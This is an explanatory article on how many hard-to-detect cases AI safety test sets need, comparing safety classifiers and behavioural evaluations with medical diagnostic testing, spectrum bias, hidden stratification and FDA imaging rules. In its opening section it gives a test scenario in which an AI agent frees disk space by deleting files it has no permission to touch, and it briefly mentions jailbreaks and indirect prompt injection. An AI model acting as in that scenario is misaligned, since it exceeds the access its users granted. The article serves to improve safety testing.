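# Hard-to-detect cases in AI safety test sets: how many are enough, and of which kinds

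## What is a hard case, and what would make a test set sufficient?

A test set is a collection of cases that developers, regulators or outside researchers use to measure how often an AI system goes wrong. Each case comes with a right answer or a rule for judging what the system does, and the testers keep the cases out of the system's training. The result is often a single number, such as "97% correct". If nearly all the cases are easy, a system can score very well and still fail often on the cases that matter most for safety.

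### Test cases for classifiers and for models

A safety classifier labels text going into or coming out of a chatbot as harmful or acceptable. It often filters incoming requests, so that the service answers those judged unsafe with a standard refusal and passes the rest to the chatbot. A test case for the classifier is a text with a label. A test set needs both harmful and acceptable texts because, as *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues in introducing one such classifier, a filter is too restrictive to use if it blocks too many harmless prompts and fails as a safety layer if it lets harmful requests through. Harmless texts can also be hard to classify. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which comes from someone afraid of failing an exam. A classifier that reacts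 to the word "bomb" will block it.

A behavioural evaluation puts a model in a situation, which is the test case, and records whether it acts unsafely. For example, an AI agent (a model that can act through software tools) has to free up disk space, and the quickest way is to delete files it has no permission to touch. A person or another model then judges what the agent did. In the agentic tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the scoring covers the model's actions as well as its final reply. *Automated Behavioral Audit* describes Anthropic's version, which starts from about 1,150 handwritten scenarios. An investigator model plays the user and the tools, and a judge model scores the model being tested on roughly 30 dimensions. The audit runs to 2,300 sessions, or about two per scenario.

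Some tests of models fall between these two designs. Anthropic's July 2026 results for Claude Opus 5 cover single requests, where the model should refuse harmful ones and answer harmless ones. They also cover longer conversations, where Anthropic counted "borderline" responses as well as failed ones.

A classifier makes a false negative when it lets a harmful request through, and a false positive when it blocks a harmless one. Recall, called sensitivity in medicine, is the share of harmful requests that the classifier blocks. Precision, the share of blocked requests that were harmful, is a poor substitute for recall. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, points out that a classifier can reach high precision by flagging only a small part of the unsafe content.

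The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) gives an example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) in which 51 of 220 people have a disease. The test detects 44 of the 51, so its sensitivity is 86.3%, and it raises one false alarm among the other 169. Overall it is right about 212 of the 220 people, or 96.4%, even though it misses about one in seven of those who have the disease.

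Prevalence is the share of the whole group that has the condition, here 51 in 220, or 23%. Suppose the study had included four times as many healthy people and the test had done equally well on them. Prevalence would fall to 7% and overall accuracy would rise to 98.5%, but the test would still miss 7 of the 51 patients. Recall is unaffected by prevalence, which is one reason safety researchers like it. But recall does depend on the case mix, the proportions of easy, hard and rare cases in a test set or in real use. The same classifier can have very different recall on two test sets with the same number of harmful requests if one set contains more difficult requests.

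### Rare, hard, borderline, adversarial

These four words name separate properties, and a case can have any one of them without the others. People nevertheless use the words almost interchangeably for the awkward part of a test set.

| Property | What decides it | Safety example | Medical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare | How seldom cases of this kind occur in use | A plainly worded request for a nerve-agent recipe | An abdominal X-ray showing forceps that a surgeon left behind |
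| Hard | Whether this kind of system is more likely than usual to get it wrong | A conversation in which no single message reveals a plan to hurt someone, though the whole does | A small, early tumour in dense breast tissue |
| Borderline | Whether competent judges could defend either label | A novelist's question about how a character might poison a rival | A biopsy that one pathologist calls cancer and another calls benign |
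| Adversarial | Whether someone built the case to make the system fail | A jailbreak, meaning a prompt written to get around a model's refusals | A diluted urine sample handed in for a drug test |

The nerve-agent request and the forgotten forceps are rare but easy to detect. Almost any classifier would catch the request, and a medical student would spot the forceps. Veiled talk of self-harm may be fairly common on a large chatbot service and still be hard to recognise.

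Adversarial cases are not necessarily hard either, and hard ones can become easy. Indirect prompt injection attacks hide malicious instructions in material that a model reads while doing a task. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra withstood 99.79% of these attacks in its internal tests, up from 96.23%. Attackers built those cases to cause failure, but nearly all of them are now easy for this model.

In a borderline case, the correct label is itself in doubt. *GLiGuard* (2026), which presents another safety classifier, analyses prompts that the benchmark labelled harmless but the classifier flagged. Some flags were plain mistakes over figurative phrases such as "burn it down", but in a notable portion of cases the benchmark's label was debatable and flagging the prompt was defensible. Counting those cases as errors makes the classifier look worse than it is. That interpretation comes from the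 classifier's developers, who have an interest in it, but any truly borderline case lacks a settled answer against which to score a system. FDA addresses a similar problem, tests that return unclear results, and advises against dropping those results. One option it offers is to compute the measures twice, once with the unclear results counted as positive and once as negative. A tester could do the same with disputed labels.

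Research on machine learning has not distinguished these properties. *Investigating the Impact of Hard Samples on Accuracy Reveals In-class Data Imbalance* (2024) notes that the literature often applies the term "hard samples" both to adversarial examples, which an attacker engineers, and to anomalies, which occur naturally but rarely. *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty* (2021) found that the bird pictures its measure marked as ambiguous included both unclear photographs and clear examples of rare sub-groups. Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar (2024), in *Dissecting Sample Hardness*, call hardness "a vague and ill-defined term" and show that 13 methods for finding hard examples look for different things, though they seem to have the same aim.

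Seedat and colleagues divide hard examples into three kinds: mislabelled examples, outliers and atypical examples. The first two can defeat a system without telling anyone much about its safety in use. If somebody has marked a harmless request as harmful, every good classifier will "fail" on it, and on a list of failures it will look just like a hard case. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (2022) similarly separates mislabelled, rare and complex examples. Outliers come from outside the population that the system is for, such as a photograph of a dog among handwritten digits. Atypical examples are uncommon but valid, and a developer may need to gather more of them. FDA draws much the same line between outliers and valid cases when it asks manufacturers to report results for people outside a test's intended use separately and not to pool them with the rest.

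### Hard for which system?

A hard case is a test case that the kind of system under test is more likely than usual to get wrong. Difficulty therefore depends on the kind of system being tested.

It can be relative to one particular system. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) ran three safety classifiers on the same harmful medical queries. Llama-Guard and ShieldGemma each blocked more than 98% of them. OpenAI's moderation service blocked 46%, and the paper suggests that its training had not adequately covered medical requests in heavy disguise. For the first two classifiers this is an easy test set; for the third it is a very hard one. (Llama-Guard paid for its recall by also blocking 6.4% of harmless clinical queries, against 1.3% for ShieldGemma.)

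Difficulty can also be relative to earlier systems. OpenAI built the Production Benchmarks in the Astra system card around cases in which its existing models "were not yet giving ideal responses", and it adds that error rates on them do not represent average traffic. It built such a set because an older one had stopped being informative. In its documentation for GPT-5, OpenAI reported that recent models performed close to perfectly on its standard set of forbidden requests. The same requests had become easy because the models had improved.

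A hard test can be prepared in advance only if some of the same cases are hard for different systems, and there is some evidence that they are. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) found that the same pictures seemed to be easy, and the same pictures hard, for two image-recognition networks of different designs, AlexNet and ResNet-50. But both networks were trained on the same photographs, so the result is weaker evidence that two safety classifiers with different training data would agree on which cases are hard, and the three medical results above suggest that they would not.

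A third way to measure difficulty is human judgement. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026), a technical report on testing applications of language models, sorts cases by expected difficulty into easy ones that any reasonable system should handle, medium ones that need a finer understanding, and hard ones at the edge of what the system can do. People can make these ratings before running any system, but they can misjudge which cases will be difficult for it.

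Finally, difficulty can follow a measurable signal. In medical imaging, lesion size is an obvious candidate, since small lesions are easier to overlook. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) gives a clear example from an artificial task, in which a classifier had to say whether a drawn curve crosses itself. The researchers estimated how far each curve lay from the true boundary between crossing and not crossing. Only 6% of ordinary curves lay very close to that boundary, against 53% of the curves the classifier got wrong. The misclassified curves all had a definite right answer, so they were hard without being borderline in the sense above. Harmful requests have no comparable measure of difficulty. Message length and the number of alarming words are easy to count, but a disguised request may contain no alarming words.

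### What the mix does to the score

Take an imaginary classifier that catches 99.5% of easy harmful requests and 60% of hard ones. Let *h* be the share of harmful requests that are hard. Its overall recall is then a weighted average:

recall = (1 − *h*) × 99.5% + *h* × 60%

Suppose a developer tests a classifier on 1,000 harmful requests, of which 5% are hard. It catches about 945 of the 950 easy requests and 30 of the 50 hard ones, so its recall is 97.5%. Now suppose that 40% of the harmful requests in deployment are hard, which is plausible if people who are refused try again in more guarded language. Out of every 1,000 harmful requests, the classifier now catches 597 easy ones and 240 hard ones, so its recall falls to 83.7%. Its catch rates on easy and hard requests haven't changed, but it misses 163 harmful requests per thousand, compared with 25 in the test.

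A test set can also understate a classifier's performance. If 80% of the harmful requests in the test set were hard, the same classifier would have a recall of 67.9%, well below its recall in service. Developers who publish results on deliberately difficult tests attach warnings for this reason. OpenAI, reporting on tests that included Anthropic's Claude 4 models, wrote that it had designed the environments to be difficult and that readers should not take the results as directly representative of real-world misbehaviour.

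The two figures, 99.5% and 60%, stay the same when the mix changes. If a developer reports them separately, readers can calculate overall recall for any mix, whereas they cannot recover either figure from the 97.5% alone.

*Minimizing the Maximal Loss* (2016) formalises the same structure, with rare cases instead of hard ones. Its example is a program that learns to recognise faces. Most of the data comes from a distribution of typical examples, and a very small share comes from a distribution of rare ones, such as a watermelon with markings that resemble eyes. A program can have a tiny average error and still be wrong about most of the rare examples, because they carry so little weight in the average.

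### Three meanings of "enough"

Someone who asks whether a test set has enough hard cases may be asking any of three questions, and evidence that helps answer one does little to answer the others.

The least demanding question is whether the test set contains some cases of each known kind. Anyone with the test set and a list of kinds can check this. Commey's proposed minimum for an early-stage application is largely a standard of this sort, requiring about 100 examples with deliberate coverage of edge cases and adversarial inputs. Commey calls the report's thresholds starting points for calibration and says that the minimum is not a universal criterion of sufficiency, which seems right. Commey also mentions a common split of 50% easy, 30% medium and 20% hard, but the 20% figure does not account for how often hard cases turn up in use or how much harm a miss would do.

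A stricter requirement is that each kind of hard case has enough examples to bound its failure rate as tightly as the safety claim requires. The tester has to estimate this rate separately for each stratum, which is a defined group of cases reported on its own. If 20 of 100 examples are hard and the classifier catches 12 of them, its true recall on hard cases could plausibly lie anywhere between about 39% and 78%. Adding easy cases does not narrow that range. *Minimizing the Maximal Loss* raises the possibility that a learning system may need few rare examples in training, because the typical ones have already ruled out most wrong answers. That would not reduce the number needed for testing, because the precision of the tester's estimate depends on the number of cases in the stratum.

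Finally, the tester has to check whether the list of kinds is complete. The evidence has to come from outside the test set, because cases of a missing kind don't appear in it. It could come, for instance, from records of real use or from people who look for new ways to make the system fail. A tester whose list omitted disguised medical requests could collect 10,000 plainly worded ones, measure recall on them to a fraction of a percent, and never learn that a classifier misses half of the disguised ones. FDA makes a similar point about diagnostic studies, where leaving out important groups of patients biases the accuracy figures and enrolling more subjects of the same sort does not reduce the bias.

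## What goes wrong when a test set has too few hard cases?

If a test set has only a few hard cases, poor results on them barely change the average score. When there are almost none, every system scores close to 100% and the test can't show which is better. Medical researchers have studied both problems for longer than AI safety researchers have, because diagnostic tests kept doing well in early studies and then worse in the clinic.

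### Spectrum bias

In 1978 two physicians, David Ransohoff and Alvan Feinstein, offered an explanation for those disappointments. They observed that a study can misrepresent a test if it includes too narrow a range of people with or without the disease, as Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) recount in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*. A test may perform differently depending on how severe the disease is and, as *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* adds, where in the body it is. Later writers coined the term "spectrum bias" for this problem. Usher-Smith and colleagues prefer "spectrum effect", and *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* gives a good reason to do so, which is that a figure measured on a narrow group of patients is valid for that group and the mistake is to apply it to everyone else.

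One of the 1978 paper's examples was a blood test for carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA), a protein that bowel tumours can release. *Evaluation of serum CEA, CYFRA21-1 and CA125 for the early detection* later measured CEA in blood that people had given before their cancer was diagnosed. At the usual cut-off, the test detected 25% of the cancers in the year before diagnosis and 14% in the year before that. These are the early cancers that a screening test has to find, though the figures are little guide to the test's performance in patients with advanced disease.

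The effect arises because many diseases come in degrees, and a test has to set a cutoff. All measurements contain some error, so a test is most likely to misclassify people whose true value is close to the cutoff. Usher-Smith and colleagues give the example of a pregnancy test. It would look better at an antenatal clinic, where most women are either well into pregnancy or accompanying a friend, than in the wider community, which includes women in the first weeks of pregnancy.

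They also simulated a disease that affects 20% of a population. When the underlying trait varied smoothly, so that many people fell near the cut-off, the test had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity (the share of people without the disease whom the test clears) of 95%. When the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, sensitivity rose to 98% and specificity to 99%.

Prevalence alone doesn't change recall, but it often changes together with the mix of mild and severe cases. A specialist clinic, for example, sees more disease than a family doctor and also more advanced disease. The effect doesn't always show up. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review that found a statistically significant link between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of 23 meta-analyses.

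Einhauser, Peterhoff and colleagues (2021), in *Spectrum Bias and Individual Strengths of SARS-CoV-2 Serological Tests*, showed the effect by analysing one set of blood samples twice. They ran several COVID-19 antibody tests on samples from 856 people drawn from a random sample of residents of a German county. Their reference test measured how well each person's blood stopped a stand-in for the virus from infecting cells. They then removed the 241 people whose reference result was neither clearly negative nor clearly positive. The samples from the remaining 615 people resembled those that manufacturers could get early in the pandemic.

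| Antibody test | Sensitivity, everyone | Sensitivity, clear-cut results only |
|---|---|---|
| Roche, spike protein | 97.2% | 99.5% |
| Roche, nucleoprotein | 93.9% | 100% |
| The researchers' own test | 89.2% | 98.2% |
| YHLO | 85.3% | 95.9% |

The YHLO test missed about one in seven positive samples in the full group and about one in 24 in the clear-cut group. The researchers fixed the exclusion rule in advance and ran the analysis once, so they did not search for a dramatic result. People near the cut-off also have the least certain reference results, so some of the apparent misses may be errors in the reference, which would make those samples borderline as well as hard.

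### Hidden stratification

Spectrum bias comes from leaving the hard cases out. A related problem arises when the hard cases are in the test set but nobody has labelled them separately. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues call this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2019). For example, the label "lung cancer" covers solid and partly solid tumours, in the centre of the lung and at its edge. If the test set records only "lung cancer", nobody can tell how well a system detects each kind.

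Their first example is an AI system that detects hip fractures on X-rays. A radiologist sorted 643 fractures by position and appearance. The system caught 98.1% of them overall, but only 90.0% of the subtle ones and 91.1% of those through the neck of the thigh bone. It therefore missed subtle fractures about five times as often as fractures in general.

Only 38 of the 643 fractures were subtle, so they barely affected the total. Without them, overall sensitivity would have been about 98.6%. If the system had missed every one of the 38, it would still have been about 93%. This is dilution: the smaller a stratum is, the less a failure in it moves the average. (With only 38 cases, the 90.0% is itself a rough estimate.)

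Another example is pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The researchers tested a widely copied model on a public collection of chest X-rays and measured its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen one without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. The model scored 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients with a chest drain and 0.77 on patients without one.

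A chest drain is the usual treatment for a pneumothorax, and 80% of the pneumothorax images in the test set showed one. So the test mostly measured how well the model recognised patients whom doctors had already diagnosed and treated. The model did worst on untreated patients, whose lives may be in danger. The problem was found only because a radiologist looked through the model's mistakes and noticed that many of the missed cases had no drain.

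A hidden stratum can be large. In a collection of X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, metal implants made up 11% of the abnormal images and were easy to detect, with an AUC of 0.98. Worn joints made up 43% and were much harder, with an AUC of 0.76. The AUC for all abnormalities together was 0.91. The labels may explain part of the low score on worn joints, because the original labelling marked only 60% of them as abnormal. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues doubt that missing worn joints matters much clinically, since they are rarely urgent or unexpected.

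They tried to find such strata automatically by grouping images that the model represented similarly. On the chest X-rays, drains appeared in 84% of the images in the group with few errors and 17% in the group with many. On the shoulder, arm and hand X-rays, the same method found nothing useful. The problem remains open in 2026. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that the standard check, which splits results by recorded attributes, cannot detect failures caused by image properties missing from clinical logs. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) makes a similar point about the information developers usually have.

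### One hospital's hard cases

Hospitals can also collect hard cases on purpose. *The Challenge Dataset* (Sanayei, Abdalla and colleagues, preprint posted December 2022) describes how Trillium Health Partners, a hospital network in Ontario, tested a commercial AI system that flags abnormal chest X-rays so that radiologists can read those first. The researchers ran it on 410 images. They took the 250 most recent in the database (they call these random) and chose the other 160 because they expected them to be difficult or dangerous to miss. For comparison, they also tested three classifiers they had trained on public data.

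| Type of image | Number of images | Sensitivity, commercial system | Sensitivity, three comparison classifiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 250 | 75.2% | 52.8–70.9% |
| Poor quality | 40 (half of them normal) | 80.0% | 60.0–80.0% |
| Critical finding | 40 | 52.5% | 37.5–50.0% |
| Unusual finding | 20 | 50.0% | 25.0–35.0% |
| Only one finding | 20 | 50.0% | 15.0–35.0% |
| Pneumothorax with a chest tube | 20 | 60.0% | 50.0–75.0% |
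| Pneumothorax without a chest tube | 20 | 60.0% | 50.0–65.0% |

The system caught 52.5% of critical findings, half of unusual findings and half of solitary ones, compared with the 95.9% sensitivity the developer had reported. The study's abstract lists 43.4% for critical findings and 45.9% for each of the other two groups. These figures are easy to misread as detection rates, but they are the number of percentage points by which sensitivity fell below 95.9%.

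Almost half of the shortfall appeared on the random images, where sensitivity was 20.7 points below the developer's figure. This part reflects the move to a new hospital with its own patients, equipment and labelling, rather than the choice of hard cases. Sensitivity was a further 23 to 25 points lower on the chosen cases. This second drop is the relevant one here, but it was measured on few images. With 20 unusual findings, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%, which overlaps with the range for random images (67% to 82%).

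The stronger evidence is that all four systems did worse on critical, unusual and solitary findings than on random images. This evidence is still limited, because all four were tested on the same X-rays, and an unusually hard batch would have lowered all their scores together. The people who picked the cases also wrongly expected some kinds to be hard. Poor-quality images were no harder for the commercial system, and it did equally well on pneumothorax with and without a chest tube.

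The system may have missed some things that its developer never meant it to find. It looks for 10 kinds of abnormality in the lungs and the surrounding parts of the chest, while the researchers found their unusual cases by searching reports for words such as "bullet" and "mastectomy". A hospital that wants to sort patients by whether anything at all is wrong would still want to know about these misses.

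The study did not measure harm to patients. The hospital ran the system in an evaluation environment, and in normal use a radiologist would still read a missed X-ray, but later. That delay could be serious for some patients. All four systems missed an obvious case of air trapped between the lungs, which can signal a surgical emergency. But estimating harm from the drop in sensitivity would also require knowing how often such patients arrive and how much the delay harms them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues likewise argue that their hidden strata could lead to patient harm, but they did not observe such harm.

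### When every system scores close to 100%

In the antibody study, removing the less clear-cut cases also made the tests look more alike. The gap between the best and worst of the four main tests shrank from 12 percentage points to 4. The order of the two Roche tests also reversed. The spike-protein test led by 3.3 points in the full group, but the nucleoprotein test led by half a point in the clear-cut group, with widely overlapping margins of error. A laboratory that chose between them using only the clear-cut samples could easily have picked the one that misses more people in the general population.

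When a test set has too few hard cases, good and very good systems both score near the maximum, which is called a ceiling effect. Reporting results separately by difficulty keeps the easy cases from diluting the hard ones, provided that the set contains hard cases. It doesn't fix a ceiling effect, because there are hardly any hard cases to report. Ceiling effects also hide change over time, which is why OpenAI replaced its standard set of forbidden requests with a harder one.

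Hard test sets can reveal differences between systems that would otherwise look alike, as the disguised medical requests did with three safety classifiers. But that comparison used only one set, so it doesn't show how much a standard set overstates a classifier's performance. To measure that, a tester has to run the same classifier on a standard set and a harder one and publish both scores.

An easy test still has a use. If a system that has always scored 100% suddenly drops to 90%, something has broken.

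### Judges tested on obvious failures

MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools, uses an easy test set in this way. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's 21 LLM judges, which are language models that follow written instructions to pass or fail another model's reply. Each judge looks for one kind of fault, such as mishandling a student in crisis or giving false information.

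The judges raised too many false alarms. A second model re-examined 140,000 replies that the judges had failed over six months, and it did not agree with 94% of the verdicts. MagicSchool therefore made the judges more lenient. It changed many of the instructions so that doubtful replies pass, and it chose the best underlying model for each judge. Most judges now run several times on the same reply, and the reply fails only if every run fails it.

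A more lenient judge may let real failures through. To check for this, Rohlfs and colleagues put together 570 invented cases, each containing an unmistakable failure, and dropped any that seemed borderline. After the changes, all 21 judges caught 100% of their cases. The researchers warn that this figure covers only severe failures. It does not measure recall across all failures in use, or performance on moderate or borderline ones.

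The warning is well founded, and the way the team built and used the set further supports it. A case stayed in only if several LLM judges agreed that it was a failure, which favours failures that such judges can recognise. The four judges that deal with the most critical faults also had to catch every case before they could be deployed, so their 100% is a result of selection rather than a finding about the judges. Some judges were also tested on few cases. For a judge with only 12, a perfect score is compatible with a true recall as low as 73.5%, even on failures as obvious as these.

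The set also left most judges no room to improve their scores, since 13 of the 21 had already scored 100% before the changes. One of these judges looks for signs of AI-style writing. On a separate set of 2,482 replies, it flagged 43.71% before the changes and only one reply (0.04%) afterwards. It scored 100% on the severe failures both times, so that score alone could not have revealed the difference.

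Most of the flags that disappeared were probably false alarms. The team audited the old flags from all the judges on the 2,482 replies and classed 99.4% as mistaken. The number of flags confirmed as real failures even rose after the changes, from 24 to 43, although the two audits used somewhat different methods. But the team checked only replies that the judges had flagged, so the number of moderate failures that the judges now pass is unknown.

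Requiring several runs to agree could lower the detection rate far more for hard cases than for easy ones. Suppose a judge recognises an obvious failure 99.9% of the time and a subtle one 70% of the time. If three independent runs must all agree, the judge catches 99.7% of the obvious failures but only 34% of the subtle ones. With five runs, the figures are 99.5% and 17%. Runs of the same model tend to give the same verdict, so the real drop would be smaller. It would barely show up in results from a test set made up of obvious failures.

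MagicSchool keeps the split verdicts in a separate, lower-priority record, so it does not lose those cases entirely. Its judges review conversations afterwards to help staff decide what to fix, while other safeguards handle conversations as they happen. Rohlfs and colleagues say the unanimity rule would be wrong for a front-line moderation system.

They do not report a separate recall figure for subtler failures. One case from the set of 2,482 replies suggests what such a test might show. During a conversation about schoolwork, a student showed signs of distress, including mentioning a note written the night before, and the chatbot's reply ignored the note. Some candidate versions of the student-safety judge passed that reply, and MagicSchool rejected them for it.

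### Test lessons without a teacher

The way developers generate test cases can also make them too easy. Oak National Academy, a public body in England that provides teaching materials, runs an AI lesson planner called Aila. A separate moderation agent classifies Aila's output as safe, suitable with guidance for the teacher, or toxic. If it finds toxic content, it blocks the lesson.

*Building Effective Safety Guardrails in AI Education Tools* (Clark, Benton and colleagues, 2025) describes how Oak tested these safeguards on more than 1,000 lessons that Aila had generated in bulk. The lessons covered representative topics, but no teacher had helped plan them. Without a teacher's input, Aila writes the most school-appropriate version of a lesson it can. A teacher's requests may push the content away from the curriculum and towards something less suitable. Clark and colleagues therefore reasoned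 that many real lessons on the same topics might belong in a different safety category, and concluded that they could not rely on the generated lessons alone.

They added some of the 45,000 lessons that users had created since the launch. They reviewed both sets and found that some kinds of lesson needed more work, such as those about events too recent to be in the underlying model's training data and those on topics outside the national curriculum. The paper gives no scores for the two sets, so it supports the idea that generated test cases can be too easy but doesn't show how much difference this makes. It also doesn't show that unsuitable material reached pupils. Oak expects teachers to check every lesson before they use it.

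The generated lessons also differed from real use in how the moderation agent received them. In real use, the agent checks each part of a lesson as Aila writes it, but in testing it received the whole lesson at once. In real use, it might block a lesson entitled "weapons of mass destruction" on the title alone. Given the finished text, which could be a religious studies lesson for 15- and 16-year-olds on the ethics of such weapons, it might only attach a note for the teacher. Clark and colleagues therefore fed both sets of lessons to the agent in pieces, as in real use.

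## What do medical imaging regulators require?

The Ontario hospital collected its difficult X-rays voluntarily. In the United States, the law requires companies that sell certain kinds of imaging software to include enough cases from important groups of patients and images in their test sets. It doesn't specify how many cases are enough.

### The American rule, clause by clause

The requirement comes from FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* (2020), an order about software that marks suspicious areas on medical images for a clinician's attention. It covers software used to find breast cancer on mammograms, breast lesions on ultrasound scans, lung nodules on X-rays and decay on dental X-rays. The software only marks these areas, and a qualified radiologist still has to review the image.

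Before the order, each of these products needed FDA premarket approval. The order let makers use a lighter process, called a 510(k) notification, in which they show that a new product is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale. They must also meet conditions called special controls. The special control that covers test sets is 21 CFR 892.2070(b)(1)(iii).

| Wording of the rule | What it binds a maker to |
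|---|---|
| "improves reader performance in the intended use population" | Show that clinicians do better with the software than without it, on the kinds of patient it is for |
| "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" | Report results with measures such as sensitivity and specificity |
| "a sufficient number of cases from important cohorts" | Include enough cases from each group in which performance might differ |
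| "performance estimates and confidence intervals of the device for these individual subsets" | Be able to give a result and a margin of error for each group separately |
| "for the intended use population and imaging equipment" | Make those results apply to the patients and machines that the software will meet |

A cohort in this sense is a stratum, and the rule lists several ways to define one. One is by confounders, which are features that occur with the disease and distort the result, as chest drains did in the pneumothorax study. Another is by effect modifiers, which change how well the software works, as dense breast tissue might. The rule also lists the patient's other current diseases and differences in how the image was taken.

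The clause often covers hard cases, though it doesn't use the words "hard" or "rare", because the features that make an image difficult, such as a small lesion or a poor exposure, are often effect modifiers too. A maker that knows these features matter therefore has to include cases with them. The rule helps less with a hidden stratum, because nobody can count cases from an unidentified group.

The clause also sets no minimum number of cases. Suppose a test set contains 10 small tumours and the software finds 9. The maker can report a sensitivity of 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 55% to almost 100%. If the software finds 90 of 100 small tumours, the interval runs from about 82% to 95%. Both results include a confidence interval, but the clause doesn't specify how narrow it must be.

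There is a case for leaving the number out, because the rule covers several diseases and several kinds of image. A number that suited dental decay might be far too low for a rare breast cancer, or too high to reach. But without a number in the rule, makers and FDA have to settle one for each product, and outsiders can't tell from the rule alone whether a given test set would pass.

### What users must be told

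The same regulation requires makers to describe in the labelling the situations in which the product may fail or perform below its expected level. FDA's examples are poor image quality and certain groups of patients. The labelling must also summarise the performance testing, including results broken down by factors such as lesion characteristics, disease stage and imaging equipment.

These duties make stratified testing useful even when a product does badly on one stratum. A hospital that knows the software is weak on small lesions can tell its radiologists not to rely on it to find them. However, a maker might satisfy the requirement for "a summary of sub-analyses on case distributions" with much less detail than a full table of results for every stratum.

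FDA decided not to require routine testing after sale, which makes testing before sale more important. A commenter on the proposed order had asked for data from clinical use, to check that products still performed acceptably and to compare the results with those in the original submission. FDA replied that it had regulated these products for nearly 20 years without requiring such studies. It had received no reports of problems with the products in the past 10 years and had classified only one recall, of a product distributed without approval. FDA kept the power to order studies of particular devices.

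A lack of reports in that record is weak evidence that the software rarely misses hard cases. When the software fails to mark a tumour and the radiologist overlooks it too, staff may well blame human error and never report the software.

FDA has used the clause for other kinds of imaging software too. Nearly the same words appear in the rules for software that helps to diagnose lesions (eCFR) and software that decides which images a clinician should see first (govinfo). The newest version, from June 2026, is in eCFR's *Radiological machine learning-based quantitative imaging software with predetermined change control plan*, which applies to machine-learning software that produces measurements from images. It adds that the test data must be independent of the data used in development, but still requires only "sufficient numbers of cases".

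Under the 2026 rule, makers can change a product after it goes on sale if the changes follow a plan set out in advance. The labelling must describe the changes and summarise current performance, with confidence intervals for the test results. A maker that updates its software will therefore need test cases again, including some from the important cohorts.

### Stress tests in the 2022 guidance

FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which also covers some related imaging software, explains how a maker might meet the rule. It is guidance, so it is not binding. "Should" means a recommendation, and a maker may take another approach if it satisfies the law. Makers of products under the 2020 order must include sufficient cases from important cohorts, but everything below about how to choose those cases is advice.

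The guidance describes several ways to test whether the software helps clinicians. A field test follows its use in real clinical conditions, but if the disease is very rare, the study may need an impractically large number of patients. A more practical substitute is a reader study, in which clinicians read archived images with and without the software. The maker can add extra diseased cases, a practice called enrichment, so that clinicians don't have to read thousands of normal images to reach a few tumours.

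A stress test is a reader study enriched with difficult cases, so that they make up a larger share than clinicians would normally see. Every case must still fall within the device's intended use. FDA gives the example of software that helps find colon polyps of many sizes. Its maker may include an unusually large number of small polyps, because the software is intended to help find them.

The limit follows from the rule, which requires the test to show whether the software improves reading in the intended population. Results on other patients can't show this, however difficult their images are. If the maker sells the software only for adults, children's scans wouldn't test the claim. Similarly, if a company uses a safety classifier only on English messages, veiled requests in English would belong in a stress test, but requests in Finnish would not. The limit gives less guidance for a public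 chatbot, because its users can type anything.

FDA also advises against choosing cases by how the product performed on them, because this can bias the results. Its companion guidance on testing software without a clinician calls the practice inappropriate. That guidance covers related products, including software that reads colon and lung CT scans. If a maker ran its software on a large archive and selected the tumours that radiologists missed and the software marked, a reader study on those images would show a large benefit almost regardless of how the software performs on other cases. Selecting the software's failures instead would make the benefit look too small.

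Instead, the companion guidance suggests images "known to challenge clinicians". The advantage is that the maker can choose them without running the product. But people can misjudge which images will be hard for software, as the Ontario researchers did with poor-quality images. A maker who collected only images doctors find hard could miss problems that affect only the software, such as an unfamiliar scanner. The requirement to cover different equipment and imaging conditions partly addresses this.

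### A bias that FDA accepts

The FDA says that stress tests change the size of the measured effect. If the software helps most with difficult images, a test set full of them will exaggerate its overall benefit.

Suppose a hypothetical group of radiologists finds 95% of easy tumours and 60% of hard ones without the software, and 96% and 75% with it. In a clinic where one tumour in ten is hard, the software raises their overall sensitivity from 91.5% to 93.9%, a gain of 2.4 percentage points. In a stress test where half the tumours are hard, it raises their sensitivity from 77.5% to 85.5%. This gain of 8 points is larger only because the test has a higher proportion of hard tumours.

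FDA nevertheless encourages stress tests because they provide information about important subgroups and can make a study smaller. In the example, an 8-point gain is much easier to detect than a 2.4-point gain, so the study needs fewer images and less of radiologists' time. But the larger gain also makes the test's overall figure a poor forecast of the benefit in a clinic.

The companion guidance suggests that a good study might address this by using two test sets and reporting results for both. One set is enriched with cases that have relevant confounders, and the other consists of consecutive cases from each hospital, meaning every eligible patient in order of arrival. The enriched set gives a better estimate of performance in difficult subgroups, while the consecutive set gives an estimate closer to performance in practice. Following this suggestion is not a condition of sale, but it is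 probably the most useful advice in either document for anyone designing a test set.

In a reader study, enrichment can also change how radiologists read the images. If they notice that half the patients have tumours, they may look harder or call more doubtful spots suspicious. FDA calls this context bias. It can alter measured sensitivity and specificity, even though a change in prevalence alone would not.

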